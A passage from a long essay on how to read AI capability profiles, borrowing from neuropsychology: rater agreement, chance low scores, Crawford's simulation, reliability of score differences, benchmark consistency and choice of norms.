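| Information integration and control | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 2.21 | 4.19 | 2.91 |
| Episodic memory | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 2.98 | 4.51 | 3.06 |
| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 2.31 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 1.30 | −0.51 |
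| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.34 | 1.58 |

None of these is a current leading system, but the table shows differences that an overall score would hide. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 73%, and stands out most in planning. Its knowledge is about the same as o4-mini's, which had 62% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy, at 45%, but the highest score for object permanence.

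Most of the scores have a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5, so the differences in semantic memory between the top five systems are mostly too small to matter. These five systems' semantic memory scores are also above 5, the top of the rating scale, although no question had a demand that high on any of the eight dimensions. A score of 6 for knowledge probably means little more than that wrong answers on these questions were seldom due to missing knowledge.

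Object permanence has the opposite problem. Only 36% of the questions required it, and its estimates depend on those for other abilities, because the same answers could often be explained by a bit less of one ability and a bit more of another.

The profiles also describe the models without added tools, tested mainly on text. Prunty and colleagues point out that a background program that tracked objects would in effect give a system object permanence. Because the profiles leave out such tools, they measure something different from what the DeepMind group proposes.

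### The capabilities that the raters could not agree on

Prunty and colleagues removed two capabilities, attention with inhibitory control and prospective memory (remembering to do what you had planned to do). The correlation between the two raters was 0.09 for attention and −0.03, effectively zero, for prospective memory. Among the capabilities they kept, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, with theory of mind the highest.

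These are close to the abilities that matter most in TSC. Nearly all the children in the 2009 study had some deficit in attention. Prospective memory has much in common with dual tasks, because a person usually has to keep a plan in mind while doing something else.

The low correlations do not show that attention is too vague to measure, because the benchmarks may have contained too little variation for the raters to detect. A written question that a model answers in one go contains little to ignore and nothing to remember to do later. Similarly, two judges who rated bowls of plain rice for spiciness would agree that all the bowls were mild but disagree about which was spiciest. The raters were within one level of each other on 79% of the questions for attention and 82% for prospective memory, slightly better than the 77% for working memory, which was kept.

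If so, the remedy is to write questions that do vary in these demands, as *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* does for attention. Prunty and colleagues were right to leave out ratings they could not trust. Still, a profile can omit something important, just as a headline score can. Theirs has no score for attention, and a reader who sees its eight scores may not notice that one is missing.

Dilution can be a problem here too. Working memory and cognitive flexibility ended up in a single dimension because questions that required one tended to require the other, though the researchers note that this doesn't necessarily make them similar abilities. Some adults with TSC in the 2016 study had a deficit in switching to a new rule but not in working memory. If an AI system had a similar weakness, its score for "information integration and control" would average that weakness with three other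 abilities.

### Whether domains are discovered or decided

Here is where some of the abilities from the TSC studies, and a few others, end up in each scheme:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | DeepMind | Prunty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No domain of its own | A faculty | Dropped |
| Planning | 1 point of 100 | Part of executive functions | Merged with spatial reasoning and others |
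| Switching to a new rule | 1 point of 100 | Part of executive functions | Merged with working memory and others |
| Metacognition | No domain of its own | A faculty | Merged with working memory and others |
| Speed | A domain | Measured separately | Not included |

The approaches agree less about domains than you would expect if domains were simply there to be discovered. CHC has the best claim to have discovered its domains, because its factors come from data rather than a committee. But those factors describe how people differ from one another, and factor analysis can't detect an ability that everybody has to the same degree. Healthy adults all know that a cup still exists when someone puts it in a cupboard, so object permanence isn't among McGrew's 16 broad abilities, and no adult IQ test needs to include it. Yet it was the weakest or nearly the weakest ability in each of the six systems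 that Prunty and colleagues tested.

Researchers who accept CHC can still choose different domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five domains, including sensory and motor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. It also notes that researchers continually reorganise CHC in the light of new evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues split McGrew's single broad ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories into two domains, which is why GPT-5 has a zero in its profile. If they had kept storage and retrieval together with equal weight, the combined score would have been 20%.

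*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a practical advantage of starting from an existing theory. Psychologists settled the structure of CHC before anyone was arguing about AGI, so nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing that a favourite system is bad at it. The paper also notes that evaluators still decide how to adapt tests and weight scores, and calls for them to disclose those choices.

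Some researchers choose which abilities to test and state their criteria. *AwarenessBench* (2026) does this for 15 functions, including several kinds of metacognition. A function had to affect a model's behaviour without depending entirely on specialist knowledge, have a place in cognitive science, and be prominent in research on language models. The last criterion favours abilities that people are already studying, so it is a poor way to find weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

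Clinicians also choose their domains, partly for their usefulness to patients. But a double dissociation can show them that they have combined two separate abilities in one score. Evaluators can look for the same pattern in AI systems. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano may be an example, since one is stronger in language and the other in information integration and control. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error, so neither looks like estimation error.

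This is weak evidence that the two dimensions are separate in AI systems, because 97% of the questions required language only at level 1 or 2, so the estimates depend on a narrow range of easy demands. A stronger test would be to give both systems new questions with language demands from low to high and see whether GPT-5-nano still did worse. The same approach could show whether working memory and flexibility should be grouped together, but only if someone first writes questions that require one without the other.

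## Normal variation: when a low score is a real weakness

The more abilities a profile covers, the more likely it is that at least one score will be low by chance, so a profile can produce false alarms that a single score would not. The argument's fifth premise is that low scores in a profile reflect real weaknesses, but in healthy people they often don't.

If healthy people take four tests with a cut-off at the 5th percentile, and the scores are unrelated, the share with at least one low score is

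1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

With ten tests it is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%.

Real test scores are correlated. Someone who does badly on one test is more likely to do badly on another, so low scores cluster in fewer people. How much they cluster depends on all the correlations in the battery, and there is no simple formula for it. In 2007, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gault published a way to estimate it by simulation.

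### Simulating a million healthy people

The method needs only a table of the correlations between the tests, which publishers usually print in the manual. A computer then does the following:

1. Draw one random number per test from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Mix the numbers so that they correlate as the real tests do.
3. Count how many of this invented person's scores fall below the cut-off.
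4. Repeat a million times, and work out what percentage of the invented people had one low score or more, two or more, and so on.

The mixing uses a Cholesky decomposition, which is roughly a square root of the whole correlation table. With two tests that correlate at *r*, and random numbers *z*₁ and *z*₂, it comes down to

score 1 = *z*₁

score 2 = *r* × *z*₁ + √(1 − *r*²) × *z*₂

Suppose that *r* is 0.7 and the computer draws −1.8 and 0.5. The first score is −1.8, which is below the 5th percentile (−1.64). The second is

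0.7 × (−1.8) + 0.714 × 0.5 = −0.90

The poor first result has pulled the second one down, but not below the cut-off, so this person counts as having one low score.

For the four index scores of the WAIS-III, an older Wechsler test, the simulation found that 13.2% of healthy people would have at least one score below the 5th percentile, compared with 18.5% if the scores were unrelated. But 4.6% would have two or more scores that low, compared with 1.4%. The average is 0.2 low scores per person either way, because correlation concentrates the low scores in fewer people without changing their total number.

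Crawford's web page *Estimating percentage of population exhibiting abnormally low scores and score differences* offers free programs that run the simulation for any battery. They also estimate how many healthy people have unusually large gaps between their scores on pairs of tests, or scores unusually far from their own average.

### Low scores in healthy adults

The simulation predicts real people's results well. In 2008, researchers reported results from 327 reasonably healthy adults aged 18 to 92, after excluding anyone who had had conditions such as stroke, epilepsy or major depression. Most took 24 tests, which produced 43 scores. On a selection of ten scores, 33% of the adults had at least two more than one standard deviation below average. A calculation that treated the scores as unrelated predicted 49%. The simulation was more accurate overall, coming within four percentage points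 of the real figure in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Even with a stricter cut-off, between 11% and 24% of these healthy adults had at least two scores more than two standard deviations below average when the battery produced 25 or 43 scores.

Older people and those with a lower estimated IQ had more low scores. Adjusting for age, sex, race, education and IQ removed these links but did not make low scores any rarer. This makes sense because an adjustment only changes whom a person is compared with, and some people in every group will score lower than the rest.

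Tanner-Eggen, Balzer and colleagues found much the same in Switzerland (*The Neuropsychological Assessment of Cognitive Deficits Considering Measures of Performance Variability*, 2015). They took 20 scores from 13 commonly used tests and counted the low ones in 530 healthy adults. The middle column shows what would be expected if the scores were unrelated.

| Cut-off | At least one low score, if scores were unrelated | At least one low score, observed |
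|---|---|---|
| 16th percentile | 97% | 73.0% |
| 7th percentile | 77% | 46.2% |
| 2nd percentile | 33% | 17.2% |

Many clinicians count a score below the 16th percentile as a mild impairment. By that standard, almost three-quarters of healthy Swiss adults have at least one mild impairment.

Gaps between a person's own scores are also normal. Chokron describes a 2003 study in which Schretlen and colleagues took 32 scores from each of 197 adults in a study of normal ageing and subtracted each person's lowest score from the highest. For 66% of them, the gap was more than three standard deviations. Without each person's highest and lowest scores, 27% still had a gap that large.

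Three standard deviations sounds enormous, since it is the distance between an IQ of 100 and one of 55. But the gap between a best and a worst score grows with the number of scores. With 32 unrelated scores it would average about 4.1 standard deviations. If the scores correlated at 0.35, as the unadjusted ones did on average in the 2008 study, it would average

4.1 × √(1 − 0.35) = 3.3

The scores of the adults in the 2003 study were about as uneven as ordinary variation would make them. Tanner-Eggen and colleagues measured how widely all of a person's scores spread around that person's own average. This spread does not grow as tests are added to the battery, and they found it relatively small.

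### What clinicians can do about false alarms

A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more real deficits. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% across four unrelated tests, a clinician would have to call a score low only if it was below about the 1.3rd percentile, or 2.23 standard deviations below average. Suppose a person's true ability is two standard deviations below average, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 0.32. This person would score below the usual 5th-percentile cut-off 87% of the time, but below the stricter one only 23% of the time.

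Clinicians can instead count the low scores and look up how many healthy people have that many. In the Swiss sample, 7.4% of people with at least 12 years of education and training had eight or more scores below the 16th percentile, compared with 22.1% of people with less. So eight low scores would be fairly unusual in a teacher but not in someone who left school at 15. The count can suggest that something is wrong, but it cannot show which low scores reflect the problem.

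Clinicians use what else they know about a patient to judge whether a low score is a real weakness. Tanner-Eggen and colleagues give the example of a right-handed patient with damage to the left hippocampus, which is important for memory, whose only low score is for verbal memory. The damage makes that deficit likely even before testing. Suppose that a test detects 87% of real deficits and also gives a low score to 5% of people without one. If half of all patients with this damage have a memory deficit, a patient with a low score has a 95% chance of having one. If only 2% of the people tested have the deficit, that chance is 26%.

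### How the TSC results hold up

In the 2016 study of executive function, 11 of 21 adults with TSC (52%) had a deficit on at least one of four tests. If the tests were unrelated, about four of 21 people without TSC would be expected to have at least one low score. The chance of 11 or more having one would be about 1 in 2,000, and correlations between the tests would make it smaller. The finding that these adults had more deficits than healthy people therefore holds, though some of the 11 probably had a low score because of normal variation.

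This calculation relies on the published norms. The researchers could have checked those norms by counting how many of the 18 adults without TSC who took the same tests had a score below the 5th percentile. With groups this small, the difference between them would still be hard to attribute to chance if three of these adults had such a score, but not if five did.

It is also unclear how many scores the researchers checked for each person, since computerised tests often produce several scores each. If they had checked ten and counted anyone with at least one low score, up to 40% of healthy people would have qualified, and 11 out of 21 would be unremarkable. The study's total of about 12 low scores suggests one score per test, but only a count in the comparison group could have shown directly whether 11 out of 21 was unusual.

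The TOSCA registry's figure of 41.3% is much weaker evidence, because clinics chose their own tests, so nobody can calculate what rate to expect in healthy people. With ten unrelated tests, the expected rate would be 40%. The 2009 study of attention is stronger evidence, because the children's siblings took the same tests and did better.

### The difference between two scores

Readers of a profile tend to compare the scores with one another, and a difference between two scores is less trustworthy than either score alone. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from error. For two tests on the same scale, with reliabilities *r*₁₁ and *r*₂₂ and a correlation of *r*₁₂, the reliability of the difference is

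((*r*₁₁ + *r*₂₂) / 2 − *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂)

Two tests with a reliability of 0.90 are good tests by most standards. If they correlate at 0.70, the reliability of the difference is

(0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67

If each test has a variance of 1.00, 0.70 of it is common to both tests, 0.20 is real but specific to that test, and 0.10 is error. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the common part and leaves 0.40 of specific variance and 0.20 of error, so a third of the variance in the difference is error.

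The difference between two test scores becomes less reliable as the tests become more highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.85, the reliability of the difference is only 0.33. A strong general factor therefore makes profiles harder to interpret even when the separate abilities are real, because the variance specific to each ability is smaller relative to measurement error. AI benchmarks are prone to this problem, since their scores often correlate at 0.7 or more across models.

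A difference can also be real and still be normal. Crawford, Venneri and O'Carroll, in *Neuropsychological Assessment of the Elderly*, distinguish reliable differences from abnormal ones. On the IQ scale, measurement error in the two tests above gives the difference a standard error of

15 × √(2 − 0.90 − 0.90) = 6.7

A gap of more than about 13 points is then unlikely to come from error alone, which is close to the threshold in Pearson's sample report. But the gaps between healthy people's two scores have a standard deviation of

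15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.70) = 11.6

and about 26% of healthy people have a gap of more than 13 points. The clinician can be fairly confident that such a person is better at one thing than the other, and should usually leave it at that.

### The dispute over subtest profiles

School psychologists have argued for decades about how much to read into uneven IQ subtest scores. In the 1970s, Alan Kaufman popularised a method of comparing each subtest score with the child's own average and looking for what the high or low subtests had in common. If a child did relatively badly on arithmetic, repeating digits and copying symbols, for example, the psychologist might suspect a problem with attention.

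McDermott, Fantuzzo and Glutting attacked the practice in 1990 in *Just Say No to Subtest Analysis*. They objected mainly that subtracting a child's average from each subtest score removes most of the general ability, which is what the test measures best. The differences that are left are less reliable, and many children with no difficulties have uneven ones.

Watkins and Canivez later checked whether the strengths and weaknesses lasted. They used records of 579 students who had taken the same Wechsler test twice, nearly three years apart, for special education assessments. The strengths and weaknesses that psychologists would have read from the subtests agreed across the two tests at about the level of chance. The two researchers have also questioned the broader index scores. In their factor analyses, most of the reliable variance in these scores comes from the general factor, and little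 is specific to a domain, except for processing speed.

Clinicians replied that they never meant to diagnose anyone from a subtest profile. Kaufman treated an uneven profile as a source of hypotheses, which the psychologist then had to check against other tests, the child's history and teachers' reports. Hale and Fiorello argued that results averaged over large groups are of little use for understanding a child with a brain injury or a learning disability, whose uneven scores may be the most informative part of the test results. They said psychologists should hesitate to interpret the overall IQ when the index scores are far apart.

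The critics have the stronger argument about single subtests. Checking hypotheses is sensible, but if a method generates them at random, checking them wastes time and some will pass by luck. Children change in three years, and some of these students presumably got help, but that could hardly have reduced agreement to chance if the original weaknesses had been solid. Kaufman himself moved from subtests towards index scores in his later work.

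The criticism applies less to a neuropsychological battery. A clinician who suspects a memory problem gives several memory tests, compares the results with the norms rather than with the patient's own average, and usually has a reason for testing memory. The TSC studies took this approach. An AI profile could resemble either practice, depending on how many questions each score is based on and whether anyone follows up the low scores.

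### Chance dips in an AI profile

Imagine an AI system that answers exactly 60% of questions correctly in each of ten domains. An evaluator who gives it 100 questions per domain will not see ten scores of 60%. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9%

and the best and worst of the ten will typically be about 15 points apart, at around 68% and 52%. Someone could easily write a paragraph about this system's strength in language and weakness in planning, although it has neither.

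Neuropsychologists would face the same problem and could do little about it, because patients get tired. AI systems don't get tired, so an evaluator can give one 2,500 questions per domain, which reduces the standard error to one percentage point and the gap between the best and worst scores to about three points. In the example of the two tests, four times as many questions would also cut the error variance of each test from 0.10 to 0.025 and raise the reliability of the difference from 0.67 to 0.89.

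This advantage over the clinic isn't available for every kind of AI test, because someone has to write the questions and long tasks are expensive to run. The scientific research benchmark in the Intelligence Index has only 70 tasks, so a score of 60% has a standard error of almost six percentage points.

Running the same questions again is easier than writing new ones, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. A hundred runs of the same 40 planning questions will show very precisely how a system does on those 40. If the questions happen to involve train timetables, and the system is bad at them, its planning score will be too low every time.

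### Whether a machine's scores vary at all

In a 2021 chapter for the OECD, Chokron wrote that tiredness, hunger, anxiety and lack of confidence all affect a child's test results. She cited a study in which 39 healthy children took a computerised attention test more than once, and their scores were only modestly consistent. She did not expect machines to vary over time or between tasks, so she did not expect evaluators to need repeated runs. She concluded that psychometric tests suit robots better than people.

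That was a reasonable view of conventional software, which gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The uneven profiles in the previous section show that performance also varies between tasks.

An evaluator can turn off most of the randomness in a model's answers, but the wording of the question still matters. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to these systems, reports that small changes in phrasing, syntax or the order of the answer options can shift a model's answers systematically. It also notes that reliability usually refers to consistency across a population when people are tested, but often refers to whether a single tool gives the same result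 again when a model is tested.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 percentage points overall and 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper attributes the drop partly to models having seen the original questions in training. Memorisation may not explain all of it, since the most leaked questions were in science and mathematics. Whatever the cause, an evaluator could have found a weakness in law with one set of wordings and none with the other.

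### Humanity's First Exam

The most direct test of Chokron's expectation is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, 2026, which measures how consistently AI models answer easy questions. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and they include Burnell, who led the company's earlier proposal for ability profiles. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

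The researchers tested 18 models several times on each prompt. The top five got 96% to 98% of single answers right and could solve every family when given several attempts. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the versions in a family, these five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The drop was far larger among weaker models, and for one of the 18 it was 80 percentage points.

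So Chokron's expectation doesn't hold even for the strongest models on questions that most people find easy. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). It often guesses when it lacks a fact, so consistency on easy tasks evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing on hard ones.

The drop from about 97% to 86% looks like a hidden weakness, but much of it is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors are random, its chance of getting four answers in a row right is

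0.97⁴ = 89%

Longer runs are even less likely. The calculation is the same as for low scores in healthy people, with a 3% chance of a slip instead of a 5% chance of a low score. The strict measure is useful to anyone who needs a long series of correct answers, but it mostly magnifies a small existing error rate.

How the questions were chosen also limits what the results can show. Kelly and colleagues started from errors that people had shared on social media, and wrote new questions that a person could solve easily and would be surprised to see a leading model fail. They then kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Five models with four attempts each give 20 answers. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, 46% of perfectly ordinary questions would pass this filter:

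1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%

The filter therefore keeps many questions that a model failed by bad luck and removes those that no model failed. The benchmark can show that models make mistakes on easy questions, but its error rates will be higher than those on easy questions in general.

### A low point that looks real

However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest types of error were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

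This is partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. But even if all the other errors came from text-only prompts, image prompts would still produce wrong answers about twice as often. If some came from image prompts, the ratio would be higher.

More reasoning also helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Working longer on a problem should correct a careless slip, but not a failure to see the picture properly. Haznitrama and colleagues had already found the same weakness with their adapted clinical tests. A neuropsychologist would take a low score seriously if it recurred, persisted despite extra effort and appeared on a different test of the same ability, and it is fair to do so here.

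Scores for the benchmark's 20 subcategories are less reliable because some subcategories are tiny. Causal reasoning has two families of prompts, basic arithmetic has three, and common sense about the physical world has four. A model that failed one causal reasoning family would lose half its score in that subcategory. Kelly and colleagues designed each question to target a single ability so that failures would be diagnostic, but these results don't support a profile of 20 abilities.

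### What uncertainty a profile should report

Each score needs an interval that reflects both the choice of questions and the variation between runs. Related questions should count together, because a model that fails one version of a task is likely to fail the others. Kelly and colleagues do this with a bootstrap. They draw 136 families of related questions at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this 10,000 times to see how much the score varies. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is about 88% to 97%. Treating the 544 prompts as unrelated would have made the interval about half as wide, so the score would have looked more precise than it is.

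Any such interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. If all the questions are worded in one style, resampling them cannot show how the scores would differ with another style. To find out, evaluators have to reword a sample of the questions and report how much the scores change.

A claim that a system is better at one ability than another needs an interval for the difference itself. Ten domains can be compared in 45 pairs, so with a 5% threshold an evaluator should expect two or three significant differences in a system that is equally good at everything. Crawford's simulation, which is used for clinical profiles, could also give the percentage of AI systems with no real weakness that would show a given number of low points or more. It would need the correlations between the errors in the domain scores, which evaluators can estimate from repeated runs on fresh questions. Clinical reports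 sometimes include this percentage, and AI reports could do the same.

Evaluators would also have to disclose how many domains they tested, including any they left out of the published profile. One low score out of five is stronger evidence of a real weakness than one picked from fifty, because testing more domains makes at least one low score more likely.

The simplest safeguard is to retest the lowest scores with new questions. The imaginary system got 52% in its worst domain by chance, so it will average 60%, its true score, on another hundred questions in that domain, whereas a system with a true score of 52% will average 52% again. Neuropsychologists can seldom repeat a test soon afterwards because patients remember the answers, but an evaluator with unused questions can retest a system the same day.

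## Norms: compared with whom a system is weak

A low score that recurs on new questions isn't a fluke, but an evaluator can call it low only by comparing it with something. In a clinical profile, the norms provide that comparison.

Norms also put tests with different units on one scale, so that a clinician can say that a patient's memory is worse than her language. Here are one patient's results, all invented:

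| Test | Raw score | Average in the norms | Standard deviation | Distance from average | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story details recalled | 22 of 50 | 20 | 6 | +0.33 | 63 |
| Pictures named | 52 of 60 | 56 | 2.5 | −1.60 | 5 |
| Symbols matched in two minutes | 63 | 70 | 14 | −0.50 | 31 |

Compared with the norms, her language is weak and her memory is fine, even though she got 87% correct on language and only 44% on memory. Most people forget more than half of the story, but nearly everyone can name more than 52 of the pictures. The symbol score isn't a percentage, so it can be compared with the other two only by using the norms.

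Raw AI scores have the same problem. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models that handle pictures and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. The models did well on vocabulary but little better than guessing on mental rotation, which involves telling a turned shape from its mirror image. A guesser gets 50% on mental rotation, which has two options, and only 25% on vocabulary, which has four, so the raw percentages understate the gap between the models' performance on the two tasks.

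Tan and colleagues also warn that comparisons between tasks may mean little if the tasks were calibrated on different groups of people. If psychologists normed a memory test on university students and a language test on the general public, an ordinary person would seem to have a memory problem.

### Comparison groups for a patient

The choice of norms can change the shape of a profile even when the tests stay the same. *Neuropsychological Test Norms for the Assessment of HIV-Associated Neurocognitive Impairment* presents new norms from a sample of South African adults. By US norms, which already adjusted for age, education, gender and race, 61% of these adults counted as impaired at naming colours quickly and 25% at card sorting. By the new norms, both figures were about 15%, as expected, since about 16% of any group falls more than one standard deviation below the group's own average. A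 typical member of this group therefore has an uneven profile by the US norms and an even one by the new norms.

Changing the norms can even change the order of the domains. In *Generating fair, reliable, and accurate neuropsychological test norms for people with HIV*, researchers looked for cut-offs that would class about 15% of a South African comparison group as impaired overall. On the US publisher's norms, the cut-off was lower for executive function (3.12 standard deviations below average) than for attention and working memory (2.16 below), but on local norms it was higher (0.98 below, against 1.34).

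Clinicians choose the comparison group to suit the question. To judge whether a woman of 80 can still drive, they should compare her with drivers in general, because driving requires the same abilities at any age. To judge whether she is developing dementia, they should compare her with other people of 80. Comparing a person with their siblings, as in the TSC studies, helps to show how much a disorder has impaired someone who might otherwise have resembled them.

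Comparing people of equal IQ shows whether a deficit is specific, but researchers disagree about when to do it. *Cognitive and Behavioral Disorders in Children with Neurofibromatosis Type 1* notes that many differences disappear after an adjustment for IQ. If the disorder itself lowers IQ, the adjustment removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. *Quantifying the resolution of spatial and temporal representation in children*, a study of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, another genetic disorder, makes this objection and gives results with and without the adjustment. After the adjustment, none of the predictors of performance on the timing tests remained significant. On a spatial test, a difference between typically developing children and children with an unusual number of sex chromosomes appeared only after the adjustment.

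The best comparison for a patient with an acquired illness is the same person before the illness. Few patients have test results from that time, so clinicians estimate their earlier level. According to *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*, they usually base the estimate on background facts such as education, on scores from tests that brain damage tends not to affect, or on both.

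The National Adult Reading Test is of the second kind. The patient reads aloud 50 irregular words, such as "chord", that are hard to pronounce correctly without already knowing them. People with dementia often keep this ability after they have lost others. *The deleterious effect of WHO grade II diffuse glioma on socioeconomic status* gives a formula for British patients:

predicted IQ = 126.41 − 0.975 × errors

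A man who makes 12 errors has a predicted IQ of 115. If he now scores 98, he is well within the normal range, but he may have lost 17 points. The estimate is rough, though. According to *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, scores on such tests in old age correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with IQ at the age of 11. At 0.65, a prediction of childhood IQ will typically miss by

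15 × √(1 − 0.65²) = 11

points. The gap is a good reason to investigate and poor proof of a decline.

This method does not suit TSC, because people are born with the disorder and have no earlier level to estimate.

### DeepMind's human baseline

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US. They chose this group because real work relies on knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education. The people would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the system. For each of the ten faculties, the evaluator would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

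They regard a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each and would probably do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring a system to beat the best person in every faculty, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

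Very few people would meet even the median standard in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median in every one would be

0.5¹⁰ = 0.1%

If every pair of scores correlated at 0.5, 1 in 11 healthy adults would have no "significant" weakness, so at least nine out of ten in the baseline sample would have one. The median is a reasonable target for a machine that is supposed to match people in every ability, but it is a poor definition of a deficit. The 5th percentile used in the TSC studies would be a better one, and evaluators could apply either cutoff to the same percentiles.

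### One system against two reference groups

People are not the only possible standard. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave six models an adapted version of the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test, and clinical psychologists scored the answers against human norms. The models are old now, but the results show how much the reference group matters. This is how Claude 3.5 Sonnet did against people, and against the average of all six models:

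| Domain | Score on human norms | Percentile among people | Average of the six models | Distance from that average, in standard deviations | Rank among the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 145 | 99.9 | 136 | +0.9 | 1st |
| Working memory | 145 | 99.9 | 146.5 | −0.4 | Joint 4th |
| Perceptual reasoning | 81 | 10 | 57 | +2.2 | 1st |

The model was weak in perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns, compared with people, but this was its greatest strength compared with the other models. Its weakest domain compared with those models was working memory. A company deciding whether to let an AI system interpret diagrams should have used the human norms and probably decided against it. A company that had to use one of the six models for diagrams should have picked this one. Neither company had much reason to worry about working memory, where the model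 scored higher than 99.9% of people.

Evaluators can compare a system with its predecessor, much as clinicians compare a patient with an estimate of the patient's earlier level, except that the predecessor can be tested directly. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues did this with a second set of tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 69% on algebra puzzles in pictures, up from 31% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models got 53% on spotting what is missing from a picture. This comparison is good for finding abilities that have stalled or got worse, but it will miss a weakness that was just as bad in the predecessor.

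Experts are the natural standard for a system that will do an expert's job. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, where leading models had reached 85% to 88%. But abilities such as object permanence have no experts, so the general population is a better standard for them.

An evaluator can also judge a system against what a task requires, without a reference group. A learner driver, for example, passes a driving test by driving safely, regardless of how other learners do. This is often the most useful standard for a buyer with one job in mind. Because AI evaluation has several meaningful standards and no default that readers can assume, an evaluator who describes a domain as weak in a profile has to state the comparison.

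### Reading across the spokes of a radar chart

A drawback of standards based on demands is that level 4 in one ability may not be as demanding as level 4 in another. Prunty and colleagues show their profiles as radar charts, with one spoke per ability and longer spokes for higher scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a long spoke for language (5.03) and a very short one for object permanence (0.27), but the two lengths may not be directly comparable.

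The rubric levels alone do not show that the system is much better at language. Prunty and colleagues wrote their rubrics with a rough idea that most adults could meet level 1 and only a small minority level 5, but they do not claim that the levels match fixed shares of the population.

Suppose that the object permanence rubric is too strict, so that it takes *b* levels off every system's score. The difference between two systems with true levels *c*₁ and *c*₂ is then

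(*c*₁ − *b*) − (*c*₂ − *b*) = *c*₁ − *c*₂

and the error disappears. A reader can therefore compare two systems on the same spoke, and say that Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.58) did better on object permanence than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reader can also compare a spoke with the demands of new questions that someone has rated with the same rubric. But the error does not cancel between two spokes of one system, so the chart cannot show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is worse at object permanence than at language.

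Comparisons between systems also need a common reference point, because raising all of a system's scores and lowering the constant *α* by the same amount would leave the predicted answers unchanged. In simulations, the estimated overall levels correlated with the true ones at only 0.12 when each system had its own constant, but at 0.98 when all systems shared one. The researchers used a shared constant for the real systems.

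Prunty and colleagues nevertheless describe planning and reasoning about actions and objects as the systems' "principal weaknesses", a stronger claim than their scales support. The systems correctly answered only 46% of the questions that required object permanence, compared with 56% to 65% for the other abilities, but those questions may have been harder.

Romero and colleagues try to make levels comparable by tying them to the world's population. They started with the scales from the ADeLe method, which assume that each extra level divides the share of people who succeed by ten. They took questions with known human success rates, had language models estimate how the whole world would do on them, and fitted a separate factor for each ability to replace the ten. The factor was about 32 for volume (how much material there is to get through), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension.

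These factors make a big difference. Consider a system at level 3 in both attention and knowledge. Since

17³ ≈ 4,900 and 5.1³ ≈ 130

about one person in 4,900 could match its attention and one in 130 its knowledge, although the two spokes are equally long. The factor of 1 for comprehension means that the higher levels were hardly any more difficult for people than the lower ones.

The idea is good, but the estimates are unreliable. To check the method, Romero and colleagues had language models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning tests, but 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the real results at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroup's unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the language models made the estimates worse. Prunty and colleagues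 wrote their own rubrics, so these factors would not apply to their charts. They suggest giving some of their questions to people, which would be a sounder solution.

### The cost and quality of human baselines

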